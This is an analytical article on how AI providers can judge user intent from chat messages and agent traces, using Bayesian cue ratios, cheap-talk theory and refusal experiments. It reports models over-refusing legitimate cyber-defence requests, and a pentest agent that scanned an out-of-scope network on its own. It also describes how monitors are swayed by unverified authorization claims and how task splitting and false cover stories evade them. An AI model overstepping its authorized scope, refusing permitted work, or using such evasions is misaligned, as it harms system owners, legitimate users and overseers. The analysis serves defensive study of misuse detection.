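# Signals of user intent in chat conversations and in automated agent traffic

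## What a model provider sees in a chat and in an agent run

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large language models and sell access to them. Part of their job is to tell legitimate use from misuse. Their main evidence is the text that customers send, the text that the model returns, and the records of which account sent what and when. An intent cue is any observable feature of this traffic that makes one purpose more likely than another. People who type to a chatbot leave many cues, mostly without meaning to. For example, they explain why they are asking, sound worried or bored, or come back with a second question. Software that calls the same model thousands of times leaves far fewer. This shortage causes the most difficulty in cybersecurity, where defenders and intruders often run the same commands.

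### Who writes the text

A language model reads one long stretch of text, its context, and continues it. The provider's interface divides that text into messages and attaches to each a label for its source. OpenAI (2025) defines five such roles in its Model Spec, the public document on how the company wants its models to behave. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the customer who builds an application on the model, and user messages from whoever uses that application. The model writes the assistant messages. Tool messages hold the output of programs, such as a web browser or a code runner. (OpenAI updated the Spec in August 2026, but the changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list do not touch the roles.)

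These labels don't reliably show who wrote a message, because the application sets them. A developer may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that no model generated. OpenAI intends the user role for what end users type, but also allows it as "a catch-all" for any other data that the model should receive. When requests arrive over the API, the interface through which other software reaches the model, the model cannot determine whether there is any end user apart from the developer. Anthropic's API has no tool role. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, tool results go inside user messages, in blocks of their own type. A provider can still identify those blocks, but a simple count of "user" messages would include tool results as well as what people typed.

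An agent is a language model run in a loop that calls tools and reads their results until a task is done. The software around the model, called the harness, writes the prompts, runs the tools and feeds back the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request (the tool call), the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation, and the text that comes back (the tool result) is added to the conversation.

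*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The loop stops when the model responds with an ordinary message instead. By then, one instruction may have led to hundreds of calls. The harness also supplies most of the first prompt. Before the typed instruction, Codex inserts a developer message about file permissions and network access, optional instructions from configuration files, and a message giving the working directory and command shell. This last message is labeled as a user message even though the harness generates it.

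In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten agent applications on benchmark tasks. The 4,641 requests led to 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or about 14 and 25 per request. They chose the applications for variety, so these averages may not be typical of agents in general. They also examined the model's input in one production session. At the first step, system text (role definitions, tool descriptions and reminders from the harness) made up 99.7% of the input. Later, the accumulated history, mostly tool calls and their results, reached 84.3%. At the 261st and final step, the model processed 166,721 tokens (word fragments) and generated 151.

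Codex resends the history with every request, so a reason that someone gives at the start is included in every later request. Two practices can remove it. First, harnesses replace long histories with summaries, and the original reason survives only if the summary includes it. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 such replacements in 35,037 coding sessions, and 99% of them removed more than 70% of the context. Second, an orchestrator, which can be a program or another model, may divide a job among several subagents, the model instances that each receive one part. It writes a new instruction for each subagent, which may never receive the sentence that the person typed. Task splitting exploits this by dividing a harmful job into parts that each look harmless.

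### One server check, written twice

Suppose that an administrator at Brightwell Dental, an invented company, wants to check a server for weak settings. In a chat window the request might read like this, with bold type on every phrase that bears on purpose:

> Hi, **I look after the servers at a small dental supplier**. **Our insurer wants proof by Friday** that the server that runs our order system is set up safely. **I have admin rights** and **my manager has agreed to a check on Saturday night**. What weak settings should I look for, and how do I test for them **without taking the order system down**?

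The model suggests checking open ports, the remote login service and the encryption settings. An hour later the administrator writes back, "It says **our** database port is open to the whole internet. **Is that as bad as it sounds? How do I close it without breaking the web shop?**"

Without the bold phrases, only a technical question would remain. In those phrases, the user mentions a job and a reason with a deadline, makes two claims of permission, and shows concern for the machine. In the follow-up, the user asks for a repair, which an intruder seldom needs. Anyone could make all of this up.

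Now let a harness do the check. The administrator set it up months ago, and a scheduler starts it every Saturday night. The trace, the ordered record of all messages, tool calls and tool results in the run, might look like this:

| Written by | Type | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the harness | Developer message | You run **configuration audits**. Use the tools provided. Return findings as JSON. |
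| Harness | User message | Working directory: /jobs/4417. Shell: bash. |
| Harness, from a template | User message | Target: **10.20.4.17**. **List weak settings.** |
| Model | Tool call | scan_ports 10.20.4.17 |
| Port scanner | Tool result | Open: 22 (remote login), 443 (web), 3306 (database). |
| Model | Tool call | check_login 10.20.4.17 |
| Login checker | Tool result | Password login: on. Banner: **"Brightwell Dental. Authorized users only."** |
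| Model | Tool call | check_encryption 10.20.4.17 |
| Encryption checker | Tool result | Accepts TLS 1.0 (outdated). |
| Model | Assistant message | {"findings": ["open database port", "password login", "outdated encryption"]} |

Three tool calls make four requests to the provider, each repeating the material of the one before. Nobody typed anything that night.

The remaining bold phrases are weak evidence of intent. "Configuration audits" is one line in a template, which an intruder could write once and reuse indefinitely. "List weak settings" could come from an administrator or an intruder. The address belongs to a range that internet standards reserve for private networks, so the harness probably has access to some organization's internal network. That makes a passing stranger unlikely, but it fits both an employee and an intruder who has already broken in. The login banner is the only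 text that names an owner, and the server shows it to every visitor. The name would help a provider that could match it to the account behind the requests, but it is weak evidence otherwise. The administrator still has the insurer, the manager, the worry about the order system and the wish to repair things, but none of these appear in the traffic.

### Aim, task and permission

A port scan is a dual-use task, meaning it can be lawful or harmful depending on who does it, to whose system and with what permission. Providers' rules reflect this. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, which customers must accept to join the company's access programme for security work, forbids using its services to compromise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. The ban also covers dual-use activity if the person acts with malicious intent, lacks proper authorization or exceeds the authorization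 they have. A technical request may not reveal whether any of these conditions applies.

A user's ultimate aim (satisfying an insurer, stealing customer records) is distinct from the immediate task (scanning one address) and from the permission to do it. The three are mismatched more often than one might expect. A hobbyist who scans a hospital's server to warn the hospital has a kind aim but no permission. A Brightwell employee with full administrator rights may be looking for a weak spot to sell. A contractor whom Brightwell hired to test the order server may go on to test the payroll server out of zeal. All three could produce the same scan_ports line, with only the address changed.

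A user's aim can change the right answer even when the task is the same. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should answer a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, since mentioning a bomb does not indicate a plan to build one. The model should decline the same calculation for a user who says they are building the bomb and want to buy enough explosives. When the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should typically assume the best and help. It should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A presumably unintended result is that the evidence about aims is mostly what customers volunteer, which can be a great deal in a chat.

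For agent runs, the Spec calls for the user and agent to agree on a scope of autonomy, covering which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop. Any subagents must work under the same scope. Hacking counts as a high-risk activity, which the agent may not undertake without explicit authorization. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a semi-structured form. This record would help a provider see what the user allows the agent to do, but it would not show whether the server's owner has given the user permission, which the user needs before authorizing the agent.

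OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the model can use only what is in the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's intent or what will happen to the output. The provider has somewhat more information because it also holds account records and may hold other sessions. A session is a series of related requests that share a history, whether in a chat or an agent run.

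OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned, whose Korean-language operators were trying to develop malware and the servers that control it. Some of their requests left little doubt about intent, such as drafts of phishing emails and scripts for extracting saved passwords from browsers. But the accounts also worked on converting Chrome extensions to Safari and configuring a VPN on Windows Server, which honest developers often do. OpenAI placed many of the requests in a grey zone of dual-use activity. A reviewer could infer almost nothing from the Safari question alone, but it looks more suspicious alongside the phishing drafts. The case study doesn't report how many innocent accounts made similar requests, and without that figure nobody can say how much such a request should count against an account.

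### How much a cue is worth

Bayes' rule gives the calculation. In its odds form it reads:

later odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

The earlier odds are the odds of misuse before anyone looks at the cue. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the cue appears in misuse than in legitimate use. Suppose the earlier odds that a session is misuse are 1 to 10,000, and the cue appears in 40% of misuse sessions and 2% of legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio is 40/2, or 20. Multiplying the earlier odds by 20 gives 20 to 10,000, or 1 to 500.

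Suppose a provider handles 10 million legitimate sessions and 1,000 cases of misuse, and the cue appears in 200,000 of the former and 400 of the latter. Blocking every session with the cue would stop 400 misusers and shut out 200,000 legitimate customers. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate sessions that a detector wrongly flags, is 2% here, and at this scale even a small rate produces far more false alarms than true detections. These figures are invented, and the starting odds of misuse, here 1 to 10,000, will surely vary between products. The conclusion is still fairly robust. Where misuse is rare, a session with the cue is almost certainly innocent, even if the cue is twenty times more common among misusers. To reach even odds from 1 to 10,000, the cue would have to be 10,000 times more common among them.

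A cue that is equally common among misusers and legitimate users has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds of misuse unchanged, however sinister it sounds. "List weak settings" probably has a ratio close to 1. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds. For example, if 30% of legitimate users and 10% of misusers ask how to repair a fault, the ratio is one third, and odds of 1 to 10,000 fall to 1 to 30,000.

The absence of a cue also has a ratio, which differs between chats and agent runs. Suppose 60% of legitimate chat users explain their job and 30% of misusers do. The explanation is then missing from 40% of legitimate chats and 70% of misuse chats, a ratio of 1.75, which is mildly suspicious. In agent traffic, the shares who explain might be 2% and 1%, so the explanation is missing from 98% of legitimate sessions and 99% of misuse sessions, a ratio of about 1.01. A monitor (a separate system that scores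 traffic for suspected misuse) that learned from chats to score unexplained requests as more suspicious would do the same in agent traffic on almost no evidence.

The ratios of several cues can be multiplied together only if the cues are independent within each group. Two independent cues with a ratio of 20 each would move the odds from 1:10,000 to 1:25. The phrases in the administrator's message are hardly independent. Someone willing to invent a manager's approval will also invent the job and the insurer, so after the first claim the others add little. The ratio for a second cue should therefore be measured among sessions that already contain the first. Ratios also change over time, because once misusers learn that mentioning an insurer's deadline gets a friendlier answer, more of them will mention one, and its ratio will rise towards 1.

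## How much of agent traffic is written by people

### Who starts the work and who writes the messages

Nobody typed anything on the night of the invented Brightwell audit, and such runs are common in real traffic. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed two weeks of traffic from a large production platform whose general-purpose agents handle coding, testing, data analysis, office work and automated operations. The sample contains 11.7 million model requests in 948,400 sessions. They divided the sessions into 1.42 million tasks, each with one goal, and recorded what started each one. Users started 64% of the tasks, and automatic triggers started the other 36%.

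The automatic tasks were lighter. The median task took two model requests in both groups, but the top 1% of user-started tasks took 39 or more, compared with 16 for automatic ones. The median input per request was 52,000 tokens in user-started tasks and 27,400 in automatic ones. (The median over all requests was higher, at 70,000, presumably because the researchers could assign only some of the requests to a task.) User-started work followed the working day, while automatic work ran fairly evenly around the clock, and most of the recurring tasks repeated at least every half hour.

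These figures describe how tasks begin, not who wrote the text. A user-started task can run for dozens of requests without another message from the user, and an automatic task may open with an instruction that a person wrote months ago, as in the Brightwell harness. The sample also comes from a single platform that runs open-weight models, so the 36% figure could be quite different at OpenAI or Anthropic.

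*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring who wrote the messages. It covers 252,557 sessions collected over six weeks from two harnesses: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, which people use mostly for communication, scheduling and other automation. It separates the input messages that users wrote from those that the harness generated, such as reminders, skill instructions and the "heartbeats" that wake an agent at scheduled intervals. All of these messages carried the user label, but users had written 75% of them in Claude Code and only 31% in OpenClaw.

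Those percentages leave out tool results. An average Claude Code session had 5.8 messages from users, 2.0 from the harness and 52.4 tool calls. If every call returned one result, people wrote about 10% of the items that entered the model's context from outside. The OpenClaw averages (3.3, 7.4 and 22.2) also give 10%, so the large difference between the two harnesses nearly disappears when tool results are counted. These shares don't account for the length of each item. The sessions ran mainly on ByteDance's Doubao models, and other models may call tools more or less often.

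### Human chat for comparison

Chat sessions are short. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) compared 15 workloads, including WildChat, a public 2024 collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat sessions average 2.3 turns, where a turn is one call to the model. More recent chat sessions aren't much longer. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) covers 13.2 million sessions of Microsoft's enterprise chat, with a median of three model calls per session. The median for Microsoft's deep-research product was 13.

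Message lengths are harder to find, but one can estimate them from figures published by Chen and colleagues, who give the size of each context in computer memory, at 144 KiB per token. The median WildChat session starts at 0.01 GiB, which is roughly 70 tokens, or some 50 English words. Because the published figure has only one significant digit, the actual number could be anywhere from about 35 to 110 tokens. AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps, starts at 12.1 GiB, or about 88,000 tokens, before the agent has done anything. Almost all of that must be tool descriptions and other setup.

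WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations, have for years been the standard sources on how people use language models. Both are now out of date, because people may write differently to current models and neither dataset contains the long chains of tool calls that agents produce.

### Are agent calls short?

The full input to an agent call is very long. People often describe these calls as short, but only the model's output and the text each step adds are short.

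The clearest figures come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which logged the work of 43 developers with Claude Code and Codex over about eight months. The logs cover 4,265 sessions and 357,161 model calls, or about 84 calls per session. At the median, a call reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, added 875 tokens and produced 214, so the added text was less than 1% of the input. The 875 figure slightly overstates the amount of new material because it includes old text that the server had dropped from its cache and had to process again. The developers were the researchers and their colleagues, so the results may reflect the habits of one research group.

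Other studies found a similar pattern. In the production traffic that Zheng and colleagues analyzed, the median request had 70,026 tokens of input and 188 of output, and 98% of the input came from the cache. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code with two open-weight models on five benchmarks and found that 84.6% to 99.5% of the input was reused context. *Observation, Not Prediction* (Ding, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that first inputs were tens of thousands of tokens long and later additions were hundreds. The last two studies used benchmark tasks, in which no person takes part after the start, so although they are good evidence of how agents work, they are poor evidence of how people use them.

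Prompts have also grown across the market as a whole. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied over 100 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from many companies. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, while the average output grew from about 150 to 400. The growth came from programming, because programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens while other categories stayed fairly flat.

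The researchers attribute the longer prompts to material that users provide, such as codebases, documents and transcripts. Their data show that prompts got longer, but can't really settle where the added text came from. They had token counts and timings but no text, and a token count is the same whether a person pasted a file or a harness fetched it. The averages also come from a single platform and combine agent traffic with chat, which includes a great deal of role-play.

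### The human-written share

None of these studies reports what fraction of the text people wrote, but an invented example gives a rough idea. In a five-turn chat where the person writes 50 tokens per turn and the model writes 250, the person writes 250 of the 1,500 tokens, or 17%. In an agent run with one 60-token instruction from a person, 2,000 tokens of setup from the harness, and 40 steps that each add 400 tokens of tool calls and results, the person writes 60 of the 18,060 tokens, or 0.3%.

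| Invented case | Human tokens | All tokens | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, five turns | 250 | 1,500 | 17% |
| Agent run, one instruction | 60 | 18,060 | 0.3% |
| The same run with four more 60-token messages from the person | 300 | 18,300 | 1.6% |
| Subagent: 200-token instruction from the orchestrator, 1,500 of setup, ten steps of 400 | 0 | 5,700 | 0% |

Much of the drop happens before the agent does anything. With the setup in place and no steps taken, the human-written share is 60 of 2,060 tokens, or 2.9%. Resending the instruction doesn't restore the share, because everything else is resent too. Over the 40 calls, the provider receives 394,400 tokens, of which 2,400, or 0.6%, are human-written.

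Zhu and colleagues published numbers that allow a rough check against real sessions. Excluding the model's own output, the contexts in their logs grew by 430.2 million tokens, of which 31.8 million arrived in steps that began with a user's message. With the 186.9 million tokens that the model wrote included in the total, the users' share is about 5%. This is far above the 0.3% in the example, partly because these developers gave an average of nine instructions per session, although the median session had only one.

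The figure is probably also too high. The 31.8 million tokens come to about 940 per user message, more than people usually type, so pasted logs and text that the harness attached to the message must account for a good part of them. If the developers typed 70 tokens each time, like the median opening in WildChat, their share would be nearer 0.4%. But the count also misses some typed text. It apparently leaves out the first call of each session, which holds the first instruction (along with the setup), and it counts as tool results any messages that a developer typed while the agent was busy. So the true figure for these sessions could be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to several percent.

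The text people write can contain strong evidence of intent even when it makes up a small share of agent traffic. One sentence such as "the hospital hired me to test this server", if true, is better evidence of the user's purpose than thousands of tokens of scanner output.

The subagent in the last row of the table has no such sentence in its context, since the orchestrator wrote its instruction. Chen and colleagues recorded this arrangement when they gave 50 research tasks to Open Deep Research, an application in which a supervising model assigns work to several sub-researchers. An average task took 39.5 model calls, spread over about 33 separate contexts, so most contexts had only one or two calls. The application put the same research brief in several of them, so a description of the job can still be available after the work is divided, though perhaps not in the person's own words.

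Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of the coding sessions collected in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). A monitor that scored each context separately would find no human text in some of them, even when a person was steering the session.

### Gaps between requests

A provider can also use timing to tell human typing from automation. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the median gap between requests near zero for agents and at 2 to 5 seconds for people. Agents do leave shorter gaps than people, but I would not rely on either number.

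The agent traffic came from a public dataset whose raw data has pauses of 2 to 5 seconds between rounds. Lian and colleagues attributed these pauses to human thinking, although 2 to 5 seconds is very little time for a person to read an answer and write a reply. They deleted the pauses, so the near-zero gap in their experiments is an assumption.

Logs with their pauses intact give longer times:

| Interval | Median | 90th percentile | Source |
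|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next human message | 1.4 minutes | 20.6 minutes | Zhu and colleagues |
| Running a tool | 0.3 seconds | 13.6 seconds | Zhu and colleagues |
| Start of one request to start of the next, after a user message | 17 seconds | 5.2 minutes | Zheng and colleagues |
| Start of one request to start of the next, in an automatic tool loop | 8 seconds | 51 seconds | Zheng and colleagues |

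The last two rows include the time the model spends writing, which is why the automatic loop looks slow. The typical gap within a task, measured from the end of one request to the start of the next, was about one second. When an agent used a tool to ask its user a question, the median wait was 47 seconds.

Consumer chat has long pauses as well. For one such service, Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the server deleted a conversation's stored state after a minute without activity. It would lose 78% of the later occasions to reuse that state, and with a five-minute limit it would still lose 27%. Most of the reuse, in other words, followed a pause of more than a minute. (The calculation counts blocks of stored text, so long conversations weigh more than short ones.)

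The gaps before human and automated messages overlap in length. About 4% of the tool calls that Zhu and colleagues logged took over a minute, and a person can type "yes, go on" in three seconds. A single ten-second gap could come from either, but a run of fifty one-second gaps is very unlikely to come from a person. Speed like that Anthropic reported in a 2025 espionage campaign mainly distinguishes software from people, and it is weak evidence of malicious intent because most software has a legitimate purpose.

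### Reading first, writing later

Agent runs also tend to follow an order. In the benchmark runs studied by Yuan and colleagues, agents began by reading files and exploring, then moved on to editing, running commands and testing. Baumann and colleagues saw much the same in sessions with real developers, where agents typically read and searched before they changed files or ran build commands. The pattern is fairly credible, at least for coding, because it appears in two such different samples.

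The opening steps of a run are therefore mostly inspection, whatever the run is for. An agent has to read the code of a login page before it can repair the page or plant a back door in it. A provider that monitors only the first few steps, perhaps to save money, will miss most of the steps that change anything.

The order can also break down for reasons unrelated to purpose. One model that Yuan and colleagues tested on a data-analysis benchmark tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95% of those attempts failed. Its longest run there reached 786 turns, apparently because it kept retrying failed edits.

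### Sessions in which a person keeps stepping in

Many sessions fall between chat and unattended automation. The SWE-chat dataset of Baumann and colleagues holds almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 13 prompts per session and nine tool calls per prompt. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 46%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

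These sessions therefore contain much of the text that a user would write in a chat, in short bursts between long stretches of tool output. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in code editors, in which developers rarely specified a task up front and instead refined their requests as they went. A provider that kept only the first instruction would lose much of what developers wrote.

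SWE-chat probably overstates how closely people watch their agents, because the developers in it are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and the researchers removed data that looked automated. Language models labeled the pushback in those sessions. In the Claude Code logs behind *CacheWise* (2026), requests that followed a tool result were, at the median, 20 times as frequent as requests that a user started. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data had 15 requests that followed a tool result and one that a user started.

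The same product can produce both kinds of traffic. A developer can assign a written issue to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which then works alone and proposes a change to the code. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes "intervened" proposals, where the developer's feedback sends the agent back to work at least once, from those with no such follow-up. Without follow-up, the issue may be the only human text the agent receives. Intervened proposals also involve later comments from the developer, sometimes after the provider has seen hundreds of tool results.

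Chat and agent traffic are two ends of a range, and a session can move along it. Zheng and colleagues found sessions that mixed user-started and automatic tasks. Sessions with only user-started tasks accounted for 61% of all requests, so the other 39% came from sessions in which at least some tasks started automatically. Product names and account types are poor guides to where a session lies on this range. The number of model calls since a person last wrote something would be a better guide, provided that the harness labels its own messages accurately.

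## Stated purpose and framing

The Brightwell administrator mentioned an insurer and a deadline and used the word "our". A reader infers from these details that the request was legitimate, though the administrator never wrote that. People reveal much of their purpose in a chat by implication, and they usually lose nothing by implying something false.

### How a request implies a purpose

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of implied meaning, which he called implicature. Listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means saying as much as the conversation needs, telling the truth, staying relevant and being clear. If a driver says "I'm out of gas" and a passer-by answers that there's a gas station around the corner, the driver infers that the station is open, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. The passer-by never said it was open, and could add "but it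 may be closed" without contradiction.

The wording of a request to a chatbot can imply who the user is and what they want. "Our database port" implies that the user works for the organization that owns the port, and a worry about taking the order system down implies that the user wants it to stay up. Someone with a real job to do usually also knows which machine it concerns and when the work has to happen, so a request without any such detail can look evasive.

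That last inference is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature lists, as one problem for theories like Grice's, that speakers often have goals other than cooperating. An intruder does, but an honest administrator in a hurry may also leave out their reason for asking, because search engines never required one.

Speech-act theory, which grew out of J. L. Austin's work, separates the content of an utterance from its force, meaning what the speaker is doing by uttering it. *Speech Acts*, an entry in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of "You're standing on my foot", said in a crowded subway. The content is that the listener is standing on the speaker's foot, but the force is most likely a request to move. Similarly, "How would someone get past this login page?" could be a student's question, an owner's worry or an instruction to plan a break-in.

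Some speech acts also require authority. If a bystander declares a ship named, the ship is not named, and Austin called this a misfire. A promise that the speaker doesn't intend to keep is still a promise, but an insincere one, which Austin called an abuse. Permission to test a server can go wrong in both ways. A stranger who tells a model that it may test the server has no authority to grant permission, so none is granted. An employee who lies that the manager agreed has made a real assertion, but an insincere one. In both cases, the text that reaches the provider looks the same as it would if the permission were valid or the report true.

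### Experiments that vary the stated purpose

Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, isolated several of these features. They started with requests for help with research misconduct, such as leaving an awkward fact out of a methods section, and had a model rewrite each one to change a single feature while keeping the misconduct. They kept 116 rewrites that passed their checks and gave each one and its original to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

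| Change to the request | Prompts | Refused before | Refused after | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction becomes a question about whether the act is acceptable | 32 | 52% | 88% | +36 (30 to 42) |
| User states the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% | +16 (11 to 22) |
| User states a personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% | +8 (4 to 12) |
| Goal changes from misleading others to improving the document | 13 | 44% | 41% | −3 (−10 to 6) |

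Changing the force of the request had the largest effect, but this is partly an artifact, because a model that answers "no, that isn't acceptable" has done what the user asked and presumably still counts as refusing. The next two rows are more informative. Users who were more candid about what they were doing got less help. Changing the goal made no clear difference, although 13 prompts are too few to rule out an effect.

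The models refused only 33% of the most covertly worded requests when told to do the work, even though they identified 91% of them as involving misconduct when asked separately.

Stated circumstances can also make models more willing to help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting around a rule, and found that models helped in 4.2% of cases where the rule stood and 24.6% of cases where the circumstances defeated its justification. The rate rose from 7.1% to 40.4% when a useful answer required no dangerous knowledge, but only from 2.8% to 12.0% when it did. Many security requests probably require such knowledge, and an explanation makes less difference to those requests.

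The main evidence on cybersecurity itself comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused or gave watered-down help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 21.8% in conversations that mentioned authorization, the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% in the rest.

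Students may have explained themselves mainly when a request sounded dangerous, which would produce the same gap. So the researchers rewrote the refused prompts without the authorization statements, and the refusal rate on that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements themselves caused some refusals, but the sample is small. The published percentages imply that only about 100 to 150 conversations contained such a statement, so the fall amounts to roughly ten conversations. The 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an authorization statement and attack vocabulary appears to be based on only about ten prompts. The models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) date from 2024, and newer ones may well behave differently.

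Monitors reacted in the opposite way in *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026). Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with real permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data, and asked eleven models whether each action was safe and authorized. Adding a bare statement that the action was authorized raised approval in all eleven. Approval rose from 40% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 77% to 99.5% for GPT-4o-mini. When the same statement was labeled "unverified", DeepSeek's approval fell to 6%, but several of the small open models ignored the label.

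The two results are compatible. Campbell and colleagues tested assistants that were deciding whether to help, while Hu asked monitors a question that the claim readily answered. In both cases, an unverified statement changed the decision.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures a monitor's responsiveness to such statements as the share of verdicts that flip when the judge receives extra context. A provider would want many flips when the context is true and none when it is invented, but the wording can be identical in both cases.

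### When a free claim is informative

These experiments measure how models react to a stated purpose, not how often the purpose is true. Everyone in the competition data was a defender, and every request in the misconduct rewrites was improper, so neither study can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how often legitimate and illegitimate users make the same claim. Economic theory does predict when that ratio should be far from 1, which would make the claim strong evidence about intent.

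Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't check. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain it with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her ability when the employer doesn't. Suppose Sally would prefer the demanding job if her ability is high and the easy one if it is low. She then has reason to tell the employer the truth, because a lie would get her the job she likes less. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

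The same reasoning applies to a chat about a flaw in a server. The table shows invented values for what three users gain from two kinds of answer, with a refusal worth 0 to all of them.

| User | Repair instructions | Working attack code |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator who wants to fix the flaw | 2 | 0 |
| Hired tester who must prove that the flaw is real | 0 | 2 |
| Intruder | 0 | 2 |

The provider can accept the administrator's stated purpose without checking it, because an intruder who tells the same story gets repair instructions, which are of little use for breaking in (though they may reveal where the flaw is). The provider has much less reason to accept the tester's stated purpose, because an intruder would say anything the tester could say to obtain the attack code, and both would benefit equally from being believed. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the operators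 falsely claimed to be doing security testing.

Many cases fall between full agreement and full conflict. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that messages in such cases can be truthful but vague, and that they can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. In a standard example, which Wolitzky (2024) works through in general form in *Cheap Talk*, users' real need for technical detail is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The provider wants to match each user's need exactly, while every user wants *b* more detail than they need. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the detail provided and the detail it wants, so larger misses count disproportionately.

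With *b* = 0.1, users can credibly send only two messages, "basic" and "advanced". Users with a need below 0.3 choose "basic" and receive 0.15, the average need in their group. The others choose "advanced" and receive 0.65. A user exactly at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either answer, so they are indifferent between the two. In general, the boundary between the groups is at 1/2 − 2*b*. It reaches zero when *b* is 0.25, and at that value or above, messages convey nothing. A provider can therefore still learn something from a hobbyist who slightly overstates their experience, but not from a person who wants the maximum whatever their real need.

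Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. If some intruders dislike inventing a job or don't bother to, honest users will still be somewhat more likely to state one. But intruders can easily erase this difference by having a model write the invented job for them.

### False claims and later conduct

A false statement of purpose can still help the provider, because later conduct may contradict it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that traffic reaches a second network in 30% of legitimate security sessions and 60% of misuse sessions. Reaching a second network then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of misuse. If the rates are 2% and 40% among sessions in which the user said the job covered a single server, the ratio for those sessions is 20. The statement can make this difference even if it is equally common in legitimate and misuse sessions,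 and so has a ratio of 1 by itself.

Comparing users' claims with their conduct penalizes lying, whereas pure cheap talk carries no such penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes two older approaches, one in which people can lie freely and another in which they can withhold verifiable information but not lie. A provider that makes this comparison is somewhere between the two. The penalty falls mainly on specific claims, though, so a careful liar will prefer a vague claim that fits almost any conduct, or will act consistently with the story for as long as possible.

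Agents can also act on their own in ways that contradict what an honest user has said. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes penetration testers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) working with language models. In one session, the tester asked the model to check connections to two authorized parts of a network. The model found a third part, outside the agreed scope, and tested it without being told to.

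In another session, the model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible direction and the tester selected it. The model mistook this choice among its suggestions for authorization, and carried on even after recognizing that the original scope did not include the network. A provider that compared only the first statement with the later scans could have wrongly concluded that either tester had lied.

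The comparison also requires the statement and the conduct to be in the same place. In a chat they usually are.

### What happens to the reason in a pipeline

Suppose the Brightwell administrator gives the whole message to an orchestrator, which divides the work among three subagents. One of them receives "Scan 10.20.4.17 and list open ports." This is a good instruction for a port scan, but it leaves out the insurer, the manager's agreement and the Saturday window.

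Subagents are separated in this way by design. Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor support subagents that each have an isolated context and a specialized prompt, according to *MS-Eval* (2026). In the system that *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examines, the orchestrator writes two free-text fields, one for the task and one for its context, and every call to the coding subagent starts a new conversation. The researchers traced some failures to details that the orchestrator knew but did not pass on. Programs built after such a loss averaged 0.18 for compliance with their specification, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The lost details were technical, such as field names. An orchestrator has even less need to pass on the reason for a task, because the program will usually run without it.

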